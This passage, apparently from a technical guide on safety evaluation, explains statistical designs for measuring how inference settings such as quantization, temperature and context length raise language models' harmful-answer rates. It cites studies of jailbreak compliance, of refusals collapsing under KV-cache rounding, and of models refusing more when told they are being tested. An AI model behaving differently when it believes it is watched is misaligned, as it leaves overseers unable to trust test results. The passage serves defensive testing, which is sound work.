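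Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array for on-off settings is easy when no pairs are forbidden but NP-hard when some are, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a dozen inference settings, because existing software can usually find a small array, and one or two extra runs add little work.

### Finding a failure or measuring an effect

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests in run 9 of the table and to about 2% in the other runs. Each level in run 9 also appears in two of those other runs, so no single level is likely to be the cause. The cause is more likely to be one of the six pairs of levels in run 9, or a combination of three or four levels.

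Four more runs can narrow this down, each repeating run 9 with a different setting changed to another level. If the rate drops only when the weights or the cache change, those two settings together cause the failure. This works if there is one failing combination and the new levels don't create another.

However, the array doesn't measure the interaction. That takes four rates with all other settings held constant, but any two of the nine runs differ in three settings. The seven-run array for 11 settings cannot even separate all the main effects, because seven results are too few to estimate 11 effects and an average. A covering array therefore suits an operator who wants to know whether any pair of settings causes a serious failure, but measuring how much a higher temperature worsens the effect of quantization requires a factorial or D-optimal design.

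### Do refusals fail the way software does?

The case for testing pairs comes from studies of ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuhn and colleagues analysed fault reports from several projects and found that tests of every pair could have detected over 70% of the faults, and tests of every combination of three about 90%. According to Sarkar and Colbourn, testing combinations of six was enough to detect all the faults in the systems examined.

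Qin and colleagues note that testers have recently begun to use covering arrays on language models. However, these percentages for software faults may not carry over to refusals. A software fault often lies in code that runs only under particular conditions, such as one browser on one operating system. A program usually checks only a few conditions at a time, which helps explain why most faults involve few settings.

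Refusals depend on a model's scores, and many settings can each shift those scores slightly. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once the combined shift exceeds a margin that varies by request. If each of six changes shifts the score by one unit, any two changes produce a harmful answer to a request with a margin of 1.5, but a request with a margin of 4.5 requires five. Testing settings in pairs would then miss harmful answers to the requests that the model refuses most firmly.

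Some known failures need only one setting. Rounding the KV cache alone removed most refusals in several models that Xu and colleagues tested. But nobody appears to have counted how many settings it takes to cause refusal failures in general, and existing experiments rarely cross more than two. Until someone does, covering every pair is a sensible minimum, but testers who do so have no basis for claiming to have found 70% of the problems.

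### Each configuration needs many prompts

A conventional software test often needs to run only once, because the same input gives the same result. But a language model configuration that gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests will usually pass even a test of twenty prompts. If prompts fail independently, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

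| Harmful output rate | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent prompts in each configuration. That is 2,700 replies for the nine-run array and 24,300 for all 81 configurations. Ten replies to each of 30 prompts would not be equivalent, because some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer.

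A single harmful answer is also weak evidence against a configuration. If every configuration, including the baseline, gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a run of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of producing at least one, even though the settings make no difference. The tester therefore has to compare rates instead of recording a pass or a fail. A covering array can easily reveal a rise from 1% to 30%, because a run would produce about 90 harmful answers instead of about three. A rise from 1% to 2% would add only about three, which could easily be chance.

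## How can the failure rate be mapped between tested settings?

Each design so far measures rates only at the configurations that the tester runs. An operator may want a temperature of 0.85 and 30,000 tokens of context when the nearest tests used temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 and contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A response surface is a fitted function that predicts an outcome from the settings, including untested values like these.

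Box and Wilson developed the approach in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951) to find the best operating conditions for chemical processes. They expected their methods to help in other fields where experiments are run in sequence and the error is "fairly small". Safety tests can easily run in sequence, but their error is small only with many replies per configuration. The goal also differs, because a safety tester wants to know where the harmful output rate passes a limit, not where it peaks.

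### A model that can bend

Temperature (T) and context length in tokens (L) are both numerical, so a surface can cover them. It helps to rescale each one first:

x₁ = (T − 0.7) / 0.3

x₂ = log₄(L / 16,000)

Rescaling temperature and the logarithm of context length puts both on a scale from −1 to +1. Temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 become −1, 0 and +1, and so do contexts of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The logarithm makes each fourfold increase in context one step. Without it, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens would be close together at one end of the range.

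The second-order model for the log-odds of a harmful answer, η, is

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂²

Here β₁ and β₂ are the slopes at the centre, β₁₂ is the interaction, and β₁₁ and β₂₂ let the surface bend. The predicted failure rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

Builds have no natural order, so each build needs its own surface with its own six coefficients. If β₁ differs between two builds, build and temperature interact.

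Greedy decoding and prompts with no added text are best run as separate configurations. In the two-token example, the log-odds of complying fall without limit as temperature approaches zero, a pattern that a quadratic cannot fit. A 50-token request with no added text would be more than three steps below 4,000 tokens on the context scale.

### Which runs reveal a curve?

An experiment with two levels per setting cannot estimate the squared terms, because x₁² equals 1 at both −1 and +1, which makes its column identical to the column for the average. NIST's *Response surface designs* points out that adding a run at the centre can detect curvature but cannot show which setting causes it. The centre run differs from the average of the corners by β₁₁ + β₂₂, and these two terms can cancel out if they have opposite signs.

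Testing every combination of three levels of each setting would solve this, but the number of runs grows much faster than the number of coefficients. Two classical designs need fewer runs.

| Numerical settings | Coefficients | Full three-level grid | Central composite | Box–Behnken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | None |
| 3 | 10 | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 243 | 27 | 41 |

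The last two columns assume a single run at the centre, though testers often repeat it to estimate noise.

A central composite design starts with the corners, where every setting is low or high. It adds the centre and two "star" runs per setting, one with that setting above its centre value and one with it below, while the others stay at the centre. With five settings, a resolution V half of the corners is enough, so the design needs only 27 runs.

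The star runs can lie beyond the corners' levels. Montana State University's *Rotatability* shows that predictions are equally precise in every direction from the centre if the star runs are at a distance of F^(1/4), where F is the number of corner runs. For two settings the distance is about 1.41, so the star runs would use temperatures of about 0.28 and 1.12 and contexts of about 2,300 and 114,000 tokens. The 114,000-token run is impossible on a model that accepts at most 64,000 tokens. The face-centred version keeps the star runs within the tested range, at a distance of 1, which for two settings gives exactly the three-by-three grid.

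Box–Behnken designs leave out the corners. With three settings, 12 of the runs hold one setting at its middle level while the other two are low or high. The design suits experiments in which extreme combinations would damage equipment or fail to run, but its predictions are less precise near the corners, as JMP's *Overview of Response Surface Designs* notes. This makes it a poor choice for most safety tests, because a corner such as high temperature with a long context may be the most dangerous combination. The design makes sense when the corner configurations run out of memory.

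### Reading a map from nine configurations

These invented harmful output rates come from one build on the three-by-three grid:

| Temperature | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| 1.0 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 16.8% |

The fitted surface is approximately

η = −3.4 + 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁² + 0.1x₂²

Suppose the operator's limit is 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds. Only one tested configuration exceeds it. To find the rest of the failure region, the tester fixes the temperature, sets η to −2.2 and solves for the context length:

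| Temperature | Predicted rate passes 10% at |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29,000 tokens |
| 0.9 | 51,000 tokens |
| 0.86 | 64,000 tokens |
| 0.8 or lower | Not within the tested range |

The operator's planned configuration, temperature 0.85 with 30,000 tokens, has a predicted rate of about 6.2%.

The boundary is less certain than these figures suggest. With 500 independent replies per configuration, the three results at temperature 1.0 give a rough 95% interval of 19,000 to 43,000 tokens for the crossing at that temperature. Including the other six results would narrow it a little. An operator who wants to keep the failure rate under 10% should plan around the lower end of the interval.

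Testing only the four corners would have missed the curvature. A model without squared terms, fitted to those corners, predicts a failure rate of 4.3% at the centre, where the measured rate is 3.2%. In 500 replies, that is about 21 harmful answers predicted and 16 observed, a difference that could easily be chance. Gentle curvature is therefore hard to detect at low failure rates, although it also matters little here.

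### A smooth curve over a cliff

A quadratic assumes that the log-odds change gradually. Refusals can instead collapse suddenly, as they did between neighbouring precisions of the KV cache. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and to 80% at 64,000. A quadratic passes exactly through all three points:

η = −3.89 + 2.64(x₂ + x₂²)

The fitted curve predicts that the failure rate passes 10% at about 30,000 tokens. But the three test results would be the same whether the rate jumped at 20,000 tokens or 60,000. If it jumped at 20,000, the curve would predict a rate of about 6% at 25,000 tokens, where the true rate would be 80%. The perfect fit isn't evidence that the curve is right, because three coefficients can always match three points. Testing more context lengths would expose the problem, but the curve would still spread the jump over a range of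 lengths.

An experiment on running a simulated chemical plant found a surface of this kind. In July 2026, Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, reported tests of language models that set purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes. To choose the inference settings for Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, Rosenthal crossed three factors:

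- temperature at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0;
- top-p at 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0;
- reasoning off, or on with a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens.

Each of the 45 combinations was run with five random seeds, for 225 runs in total. The outcome was control error, the column's total deviation from its targets over time. The experiment did not measure refusals or harmful output, so the results show that inference settings can cause a sharp drop in performance, but not where one would occur in a safety test.

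With reasoning off, control error was close to zero from temperature 0 to 0.6. Performance dropped sharply at 0.8 and became unstable at 1.0. Turning on reasoning with the larger budget removed the instability at 1.0 and brought the error back close to zero.

Many smaller experiments would have missed this pattern. A test at temperatures 0, 0.3 and 0.6 would have shown a flat surface, with no sign of the problem at 0.8. It would also have shown no benefit from reasoning, because there was almost no error to remove at those temperatures. A test at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 would have shown a problem at 1.0, but not where between 0.5 and 1.0 it began. The interaction between temperature and reasoning is also a good reason to fit a separate surface for each reasoning setting.

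Rosenthal chose a temperature of 0.3 because it was well inside the plateau, while 0.6 was near its edge. Ten runs at 0.3, with top-p at 0.95 and reasoning off, gave an average error of less than a ten-thousandth of the acceptable limit. An operator with a refusal map could likewise choose settings by their distance from the failure region as well as their predicted rate. The plateau was found with one model in one undisturbed scenario. The study's main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran at a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning on.

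When the failure rate is likely to jump at a boundary between settings, the tester can map which side of the boundary each configuration lies on instead of fitting the rate. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, compared the two approaches on simulations whose output jumps. In one, a genetic circuit with four varying parameters settled into one of two states. They scored each map with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect map. After up to 250 simulations, the maps made by fitting the output never reached 0.95 in any repetition. Classifying each simulation by its final state worked much better, and their version of this method sometimes reached 0.99.

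Their simulations always give the same output for the same input, so each label is certain, but refusal tests are noisier. If the limit is 10% and a configuration's true failure rate is 9%, about 30% of tests with 300 independent replies would measure 10% or more. Classification therefore works well when the failure rate jumps, for example from 2% to 80%, because a wrong label is then very unlikely. When the rate rises gradually, it is better to model the rate itself. If the rate both jumps and rises gradually, the tester can locate the jump first and then fit a separate surface on each side.

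### Letting the data set the shape

A tester who doesn't know how the failure rate varies across the settings can spread the runs evenly over the whole range. One such space-filling method, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each setting's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Twelve runs would then cover 12 temperatures and 12 context lengths, while the three-by-three grid covers only three of each. This makes the tester more likely to notice a sharp change in the failure rate, but no temperature or context length repeats, so the tester can't compare levels directly.

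A Gaussian process can turn these scattered results into a map without assuming a quadratic. It assumes that configurations with similar settings have similar log-odds, and a common formula for the covariance between two configurations x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2ℓᵢ²))

The value s sets how much the surface varies overall. Each length scale ℓᵢ sets how far apart two values of setting i must be before results at one are little help in predicting results at the other. Software can estimate the length scales from the data. For every untested configuration, the fitted process gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the tested configurations.

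The data are counts of harmful answers, so the model also needs a rule connecting the surface to those counts. If n replies include h harmful ones, then

h ~ Binomial(n, p(x)), with log-odds of p(x) equal to f(x)

where f is the surface. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, use a close relative of this model for single yes-or-no answers, with the normal distribution function in place of log-odds. Neither version has an exact formula for μ and σ, so software approximates them.

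In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a simpler noise model to search for prompts on which a model fails. They treat the yes-or-no scores as if they had Gaussian noise, which keeps the calculations exact. A version designed for yes-or-no outcomes often did worse in their tests, though they caution that it needs more study. Their map covers prompts, not inference settings. With hundreds of replies per configuration, Gaussian noise is a reasonable approximation for moderate failure rates, but a poor one when a run has only two or three harmful answers.

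A Gaussian process with a smooth covariance function blurs abrupt changes in the failure rate. The fitted maps that did badly in Betti and colleagues' comparison were Gaussian processes, even though they used a covariance function that allows for roughness.

### Choosing the next run near the limit

Space-filling runs waste replies when most of the range is clearly safe. Level-set methods concentrate tests near the boundary where the predicted failure rate crosses the limit. The tester fits a Gaussian process to a few initial runs, uses a formula called an acquisition rule to choose the next configuration, tests it and refits the Gaussian process with the new result.

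If γ is the limit in log-odds, the probability that a configuration is below the limit is

π(x) = Φ((γ − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One simple rule picks the configuration with the largest value of min(π, 1 − π), which is where the model is least sure which side of the limit it lies on.

Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, explain a flaw in this rule. If a configuration's true rate is almost exactly 10%, the probability can stay near one half however often the tester runs it, so the rule keeps returning to the same place. The "straddle" rule, which Letham and colleagues also tested, gives more weight to uncertainty:

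a(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|

The tester runs the configuration with the highest score. In this invented example, the limit is again 10%, so γ is −2.2:

| Temperature and context | Predicted rate | μ | σ | Chance of being above the limit | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 8,000 tokens | 2.4% | −3.7 | 0.3 | Under 0.1% | −0.91 |
| 0.9, 48,000 tokens | 9.1% | −2.3 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.29 |
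| 0.8, 64,000 tokens | 6.9% | −2.6 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.58 |

The simple rule would choose the second configuration. The straddle rule chooses the third because much less is known about it, even though it is predicted to be safer.

Ishibashi and colleagues' own rule adds a tolerance around the limit. Once a configuration's failure rate almost certainly lies within the tolerance, the search classes that configuration as too close to the limit to classify as above or below, and moves elsewhere. To decide when to stop, the method takes the smallest of three probabilities for each candidate: that its failure rate is above the limit, below the limit, or outside the tolerance. The search can stop with 95% confidence when these values add up to 0.05 or less. For 60 candidate configurations, that means an average below 0.001 each, which may take many replies. The guarantee also depends on the Gaussian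 process describing the surface well, so a sudden jump in the failure rate could invalidate it.

These methods work best with few settings. On a test problem with two settings, Letham and colleagues found that the straddle rule was among the best and clearly beat quasi-random sampling, which spreads tests evenly across the range. With eight settings, it did worse than quasi-random sampling. Rules based only on the uncertainty at a single point tend to choose the edges of the range, where uncertainty is high but a result reveals little about the rest of the map. Rules that estimated how a new result would change the whole map did better.

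Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* that the search space also grows exponentially with the number of settings. It therefore makes sense to screen the settings first and map only two or three numerical ones. The tester should also reserve some runs for places far from the current boundary, because Betti and colleagues warn that their adaptive search refines a boundary it has already found and may miss a separate failure region.

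### Extrapolation, noise and transfer

A quadratic can go badly wrong outside the range of its data. In the nine-configuration example, the fitted surface predicts that at 4,000 tokens, lowering the temperature from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the rate from 2.2% to 3.2%. Nothing in the data suggests this rise, which comes from the curve turning upwards at low temperatures. The curve also keeps rising above temperature 1.0, although real models may become too incoherent there to give harmful answers. A Gaussian process usually returns to its overall average far from its data, with a wide interval that at least shows the lack of evidence.

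Noise also varies across the map. With 500 independent replies, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.31 at a rate of 2.2% and 0.12 at 16.8%. In percentage points, the lower rate has the smaller standard error, about 0.7 compared with 1.7. Ordinary least squares would treat all nine results as equally precise. It also can't fit log-odds for a run with no harmful answers, because they are minus infinity. Fitting the counts directly with logistic regression avoids both problems.

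Each map describes one model, one build and one set of prompts, with the other settings fixed. Since copyright requests were much less stable than self-harm requests in Larsen's tests, a different mix of prompts could move the boundary even if the model stayed the same. A tester might save runs by starting from the map of a closely related model. In a similar approach, Huang and colleagues used earlier models' scores to predict a new model's average score. Close relatives helped a lot, but a poor choice of earlier models raised the error by up to 100 times. After a change of build or chat template, the tester should therefore rerun several configurations on both sides of the old boundary before relying on any part of the map.

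## How many prompts and repeated samples does an interaction need?

If a configuration's true harmful output rate is 10%, a test of 500 prompts usually measures it to within about 2.6 percentage points. An interaction combines four such rates, and the error in each adds to its uncertainty, so measuring it equally precisely requires a much larger test.

### The error in four rates

Suppose each of four configurations gets n prompts of its own, with one reply to each. The errors in the four rates are then independent, so their variances add. The standard error of p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ is

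√[(p₁₁(1 − p₁₁) + p₁₀(1 − p₁₀) + p₀₁(1 − p₀₁) + p₀₀(1 − p₀₀)) / n]

When all four rates are near 10%, p(1 − p) is about 0.09 for each. With 500 prompts per configuration, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 0.09 / 500), or 2.7 percentage points.

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors in size: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four results in five get there. Here that means an interaction of 7.5 points. Detecting an interaction of size δ takes

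n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.09 / δ²

prompts in each configuration.

| Interaction to detect | Prompts per configuration, four configurations | Prompts per configuration, 16-run factorial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,130 | 280 |
| 3 points | 3,100 | 780 |
| 2 points | 7,100 | 1,760 |

In the 16-run design, each combination of two settings appears in four configurations, so the analyst can pool them. The total is the same, about 12,500 replies for a 3-point interaction, but in the five-setting design those replies serve all ten pairs of settings. (These numbers apply to factorial contrasts too, since halving the interaction also halves its standard error.)

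*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why a study large enough for main effects can be far too small for interactions. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If it is also half as large, detecting it takes 16 times as many observations. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for this interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. The factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes. An interaction twice as large as the main effect needs no more data than the main effect.

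In small studies, people may also mistake a difference in significance for an interaction. With 500 prompts per configuration, quantization might add 4.5 points at high temperature, which is significant, and 2.5 points at low temperature, which is not. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the results don't show that temperature changes the effect of quantization. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many underpowered studies of interactions appear to work.

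### Using the same prompts everywhere

Testers usually send the same prompts to every configuration, so differences in risk between prompts largely cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance for two models that answer the same questions. Extended to four configurations with similar rates, it becomes

variance of the interaction = (τ² + 4w/K) / n

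where n is the number of prompts and K the number of replies to each prompt in each configuration. The within-prompt variance, w, measures how much replies to one prompt vary under the same settings. It is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts, where p is each prompt's own rate. The between-prompt variance, τ², measures how much the true interaction differs from one prompt to another.

At a 10% rate, the total variance of 0.09 might split equally, with 0.045 each within and between prompts. Kaya's forced-start test suggests that this is plausible, because when the 16-bit models sampled their replies, the variance within prompts was 0.075 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.091 for Llama-3.2-3B, roughly half of the total calculated from their greedy rates. An invented value of 0.04 for τ² gives the interaction a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts.

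With these values, 500 shared prompts with one reply per prompt in each configuration give a standard error of 2.1 points, so the smallest detectable interaction falls from 7.5 points to 5.9. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 1,900 prompts and 7,700 replies. In the 16-run design, sharing prompts lowers the number per configuration only slightly, from 780 to about 740, because pooling has already averaged out much of the sampling noise. But it reduces the total number of different prompts from 12,500 to 740.

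### More prompts or more replies?

Repeated replies reduce only the w part of the variance. The table divides a fixed budget of 8,000 replies among four configurations, using the same values of w and τ².

| Prompts | Replies per prompt in each configuration | Standard error | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
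| 500 | 4 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |

If new prompts take no extra work to obtain, sampling a reply to a new prompt is always better than sampling another reply to an old one. With only 300 prompts, no number of repeats would make a 3-point interaction detectable with 80% power, because τ² alone keeps the smallest detectable interaction from falling below 3.2 points.

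Good prompts do cost something to write and check. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of repeats for a single score. The same reasoning for an interaction gives

K = √(w × c_p / (τ² × c_g))

where c_p is the cost of a new prompt and c_g is the cost of generating and judging one reply. If a prompt costs as much as 20 replies, the best K in this example is about 5.

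The value of repeats depends on what the tester is measuring. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each, at temperature 0.3. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on shared questions and found that, at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, noise from sampling the answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. Both results can hold because comparing models on the same questions cancels much of the difference in difficulty. An interaction is also a comparison, so Wang's result is probably the better guide, though both studies measured correctness instead of refusals.

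At temperature 0, replies barely vary, so one per prompt is enough. Larsen recommends three samples per prompt at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Greedy decoding is still a poor substitute for sampling, because it can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the between-question variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every chance into 0 or 1, which triples that variance to 1/4.

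Treating repeated samples as new prompts gives the wrong margin of error. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooling all the runs made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and twice as wide as necessary for describing the 99 problems tested. Intervals that are too narrow are the dangerous mistake in safety testing, because testers normally want to know about requests that users haven't sent yet.

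Paraphrases and translations have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse more often when told they are being tested. Its 47,880 replies came from only 399 original prompts in six languages, so its regression grouped replies by original prompt. Miller found that allowing for related questions can triple the standard error.

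The tester can estimate w and τ² from a pilot with two or three replies per prompt in each of the four configurations. The estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed interaction across prompts, minus 4w/K.

### A model for the whole experiment

A mixed-effects logistic model can analyse all the replies together. It combines average effects of the settings, called fixed effects, with random effects that differ between prompts. For prompt i, let A be −½ for the original weights and +½ for the 4-bit build, and let T be −½ for low temperature and +½ for high. The log-odds of a harmful answer are

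β₀ + β₁A + β₂T + β₃AT + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢA + u₂ᵢT + u₃ᵢAT

β₁ and β₂ are the main effects, and β₃ is the interaction in log-odds. If the analyst codes the levels as 0 and 1 instead, β₃ stays the same but β₁ becomes the effect of quantization at low temperature only.

The u terms are random effects, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. As in the CAFE software, u₀ᵢ gives each prompt its own baseline. The other terms let the effects of quantization, temperature and their interaction vary by prompt. Without them, the model would treat related replies as independent, and its intervals would be too narrow. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) warns of overly narrow intervals in its own regressions on multilingual tests.

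Separating u₃ᵢ from sampling noise requires repeated replies. *DEPART* (2026), a study of differences between languages, left out its highest-order random interaction because it had only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language.

To report the result in percentage points, the analyst averages the model's predicted probabilities over the prompts in each configuration, then calculates the interaction from the four averages. Repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the prompts gives an interval. Each resample should keep all replies to a prompt together.

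Simulation can estimate the power of this model, for which there is no simple formula. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge psychology research unit, describes generating many artificial data sets with a known interaction, fitting the model to each, and counting how often the result is significant. The pilot provides realistic variances for the artificial data.

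### When a configuration has no failures

If the baseline configuration produces no harmful answers, logistic regression with an interaction term has no finite solution. The tester should still keep that configuration, because zero harmful answers in 500 independent prompts puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

A Bayesian analysis gives finite estimates by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before the test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses priors that lead to simple formulas. For yes-or-no labels, a Beta(a, a) prior and h harmful answers in n replies give an average estimate of (h + a) / (n + 2a). With no harmful answers in 500 replies, a uniform prior (a = 1) gives 0.2%, while a = 0.1 gives 0.02%.

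That choice can change the estimated interaction. Suppose 500 replies from each of four configurations include 0 harmful answers with neither change, 5 with each change alone, and 30 with both.

| Prior | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| a = 0.1 | 4.0 | −2.1 |

The log-odds result depends almost entirely on how close to zero the prior allows the baseline to be. Percentage points are therefore a better scale for the main result when a configuration has few or no failures. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared five priors on several benchmarks and found that the choice of prior matters most when there are few replies.

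*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends mildly informative priors and partial pooling, in which estimates for related groups inform one another. This keeps estimates stable when data are sparse. It is still worth rerunning the analysis with a second prior to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Builds are slow to change

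A tester can change the temperature with every request, but changing the weights means loading another build. In practice, the tester loads one build, runs it at every temperature and then loads the next. Kaya worked this way, with one model in memory at a time on a 16 GB machine.

Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm experiments in which one treatment, such as irrigation, covered a whole plot while seed varieties differed within it. Here each load is a plot. A software update or a wrong chat template can shift every result from one load, and running more prompts in that load will not average out the shift.

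If such shifts have a standard deviation of σ_L and the tester loads each of two builds L times, the shifts add 2σ_L²/L to the variance of the difference between the builds. The 2.8-point gap between two nominally identical Banterhearts runs would be consistent with a σ_L of about 2 points. With one load per build, the standard error of the precision effect would then be at least 2.8 points. Loading each build four times would halve that minimum to 1.4 points.

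If a load shifts the results at both temperatures equally, the shift cancels when the tester compares the temperatures within that load. The experiment can therefore measure the interaction between precision and temperature with less error than the main effect of precision, although interactions usually have more error than main effects. If loads can also change the effect of temperature, the interaction needs repeated loads too.

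Each effect therefore has its own error term, the variation against which the analyst should judge it.

| Question | Error term | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Does this build differ from the original? | Variation between loads of the same build, plus variation between prompts | More loads and prompts |
| Does temperature matter? | Variation in its effect between prompts, plus sampling noise | More prompts |
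| Do this build and temperature interact? | Variation in the interaction between prompts, plus sampling noise | More prompts |
| Do 4-bit weights in general interact with temperature? | Variation in the interaction between builds | More builds |

Testing one build thousands of times would not show how much compliance varies between builds. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the changes in compliance from six random versions of Llama's rounding error had a standard deviation of about 5 points, though some of that was sampling noise. Real builds may vary less.

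A model that omits the interactions also has a misleading error term. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) notes that the leftover variation in its main-effects model includes both interactions and noise between repeats.

The tester should load the builds in random order, at least twice each, so that gradual changes don't look like an effect of precision. KV cache precision usually needs the same treatment because engines set it at startup. Within each load, the tester can run the temperatures in random order.

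### Planning for several interactions

Five settings form ten pairs. If none of the pairs interacts and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. Holm's correction, used by Kaya and by Garg and colleagues, keeps that chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Keeping 80% power at the strictest threshold takes about 70% more prompts than a single test at the 5% level.

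Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single hierarchical model makes such corrections unnecessary. That is reasonable only if the model shrinks its estimates of weakly supported interactions towards zero. Fitting ten unrestricted interactions in one regression does not remove the false alarms.

Naming one or two primary interactions in advance reduces the number of prompts and samples needed. A preregistration, a dated plan written before data collection, should also state the scale for the interaction, the numbers of prompts and replies, the judge, and the rules for excluding a build. Kaya registered the main tests and listed later changes, such as a different test for the human labels. But the plan was in a private repository, so outsiders must request its history to check the dates.

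Kaya's results also show why researchers should retest a striking result on new prompts. On 200 development prompts, 4-bit weights lowered Llama's compliance by 14.5 points and raised Qwen3-4B's by 10.0. On 400 new prompts, the changes shrank to 10.3 and 3.8 points, and Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant.

### No interaction, or only a small one?

A non-significant interaction does not show that two settings act separately. Suppose the estimated interaction is +1 percentage point with a standard error of 2.7. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +6, so the data are compatible with as many as 60 extra harmful answers per thousand harmful requests.

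An equivalence test checks whether the interaction is small enough to ignore. The tester chooses a margin in advance and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Kaya used a margin of ±5 points for changes in compliance. In the forced-start test, 4-bit Llama passed on the judge model's labels, with an interval of −3.0 to +3.0, but did not pass on human labels, where the interval was −9.1 to +10.7.

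Kaya also tested whether rewording harmful requests changed the effect of quantization. The 95% intervals for all six estimates included zero, which Kaya reports as no sign of an interaction. But the estimates ranged from −2.3 to +5.0 points, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 2 points or more, so none would have passed the same ±5-point equivalence test.

Showing that an interaction is small takes slightly more data than detecting one of the same size. If each configuration is tested on different prompts and failure rates are near 10%, the tester needs about 3,400 prompts per configuration for an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is within ±3 points when its true value is zero. An operator worried only about extra harm can test just the upper limit, which takes about 2,500. The margin should reflect the baseline failure rate, since 3 extra points matter far more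 when a model fails 1% of the time than when it fails 30% of the time.

Luettgau and colleagues instead suggest treating two systems as performing equivalently if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With few samples, two systems can meet this rule even if their rates differ widely. For example, a configuration with 3 harmful answers in 20 replies has an interval of roughly 5% to 36%. That contains the 9% to 11% interval of a well-tested configuration, although the first configuration's true rate could be three times as high. A margin fixed in advance avoids this problem, because too little data makes the interval too wide to fit within the margin.

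## Are the labels still reliable when the settings change?

A larger test reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently mislabels certain kinds of reply. If one configuration produces more of those replies than another, the judge's mistakes can look like an effect of the settings.

### How a judge can create or hide an interaction

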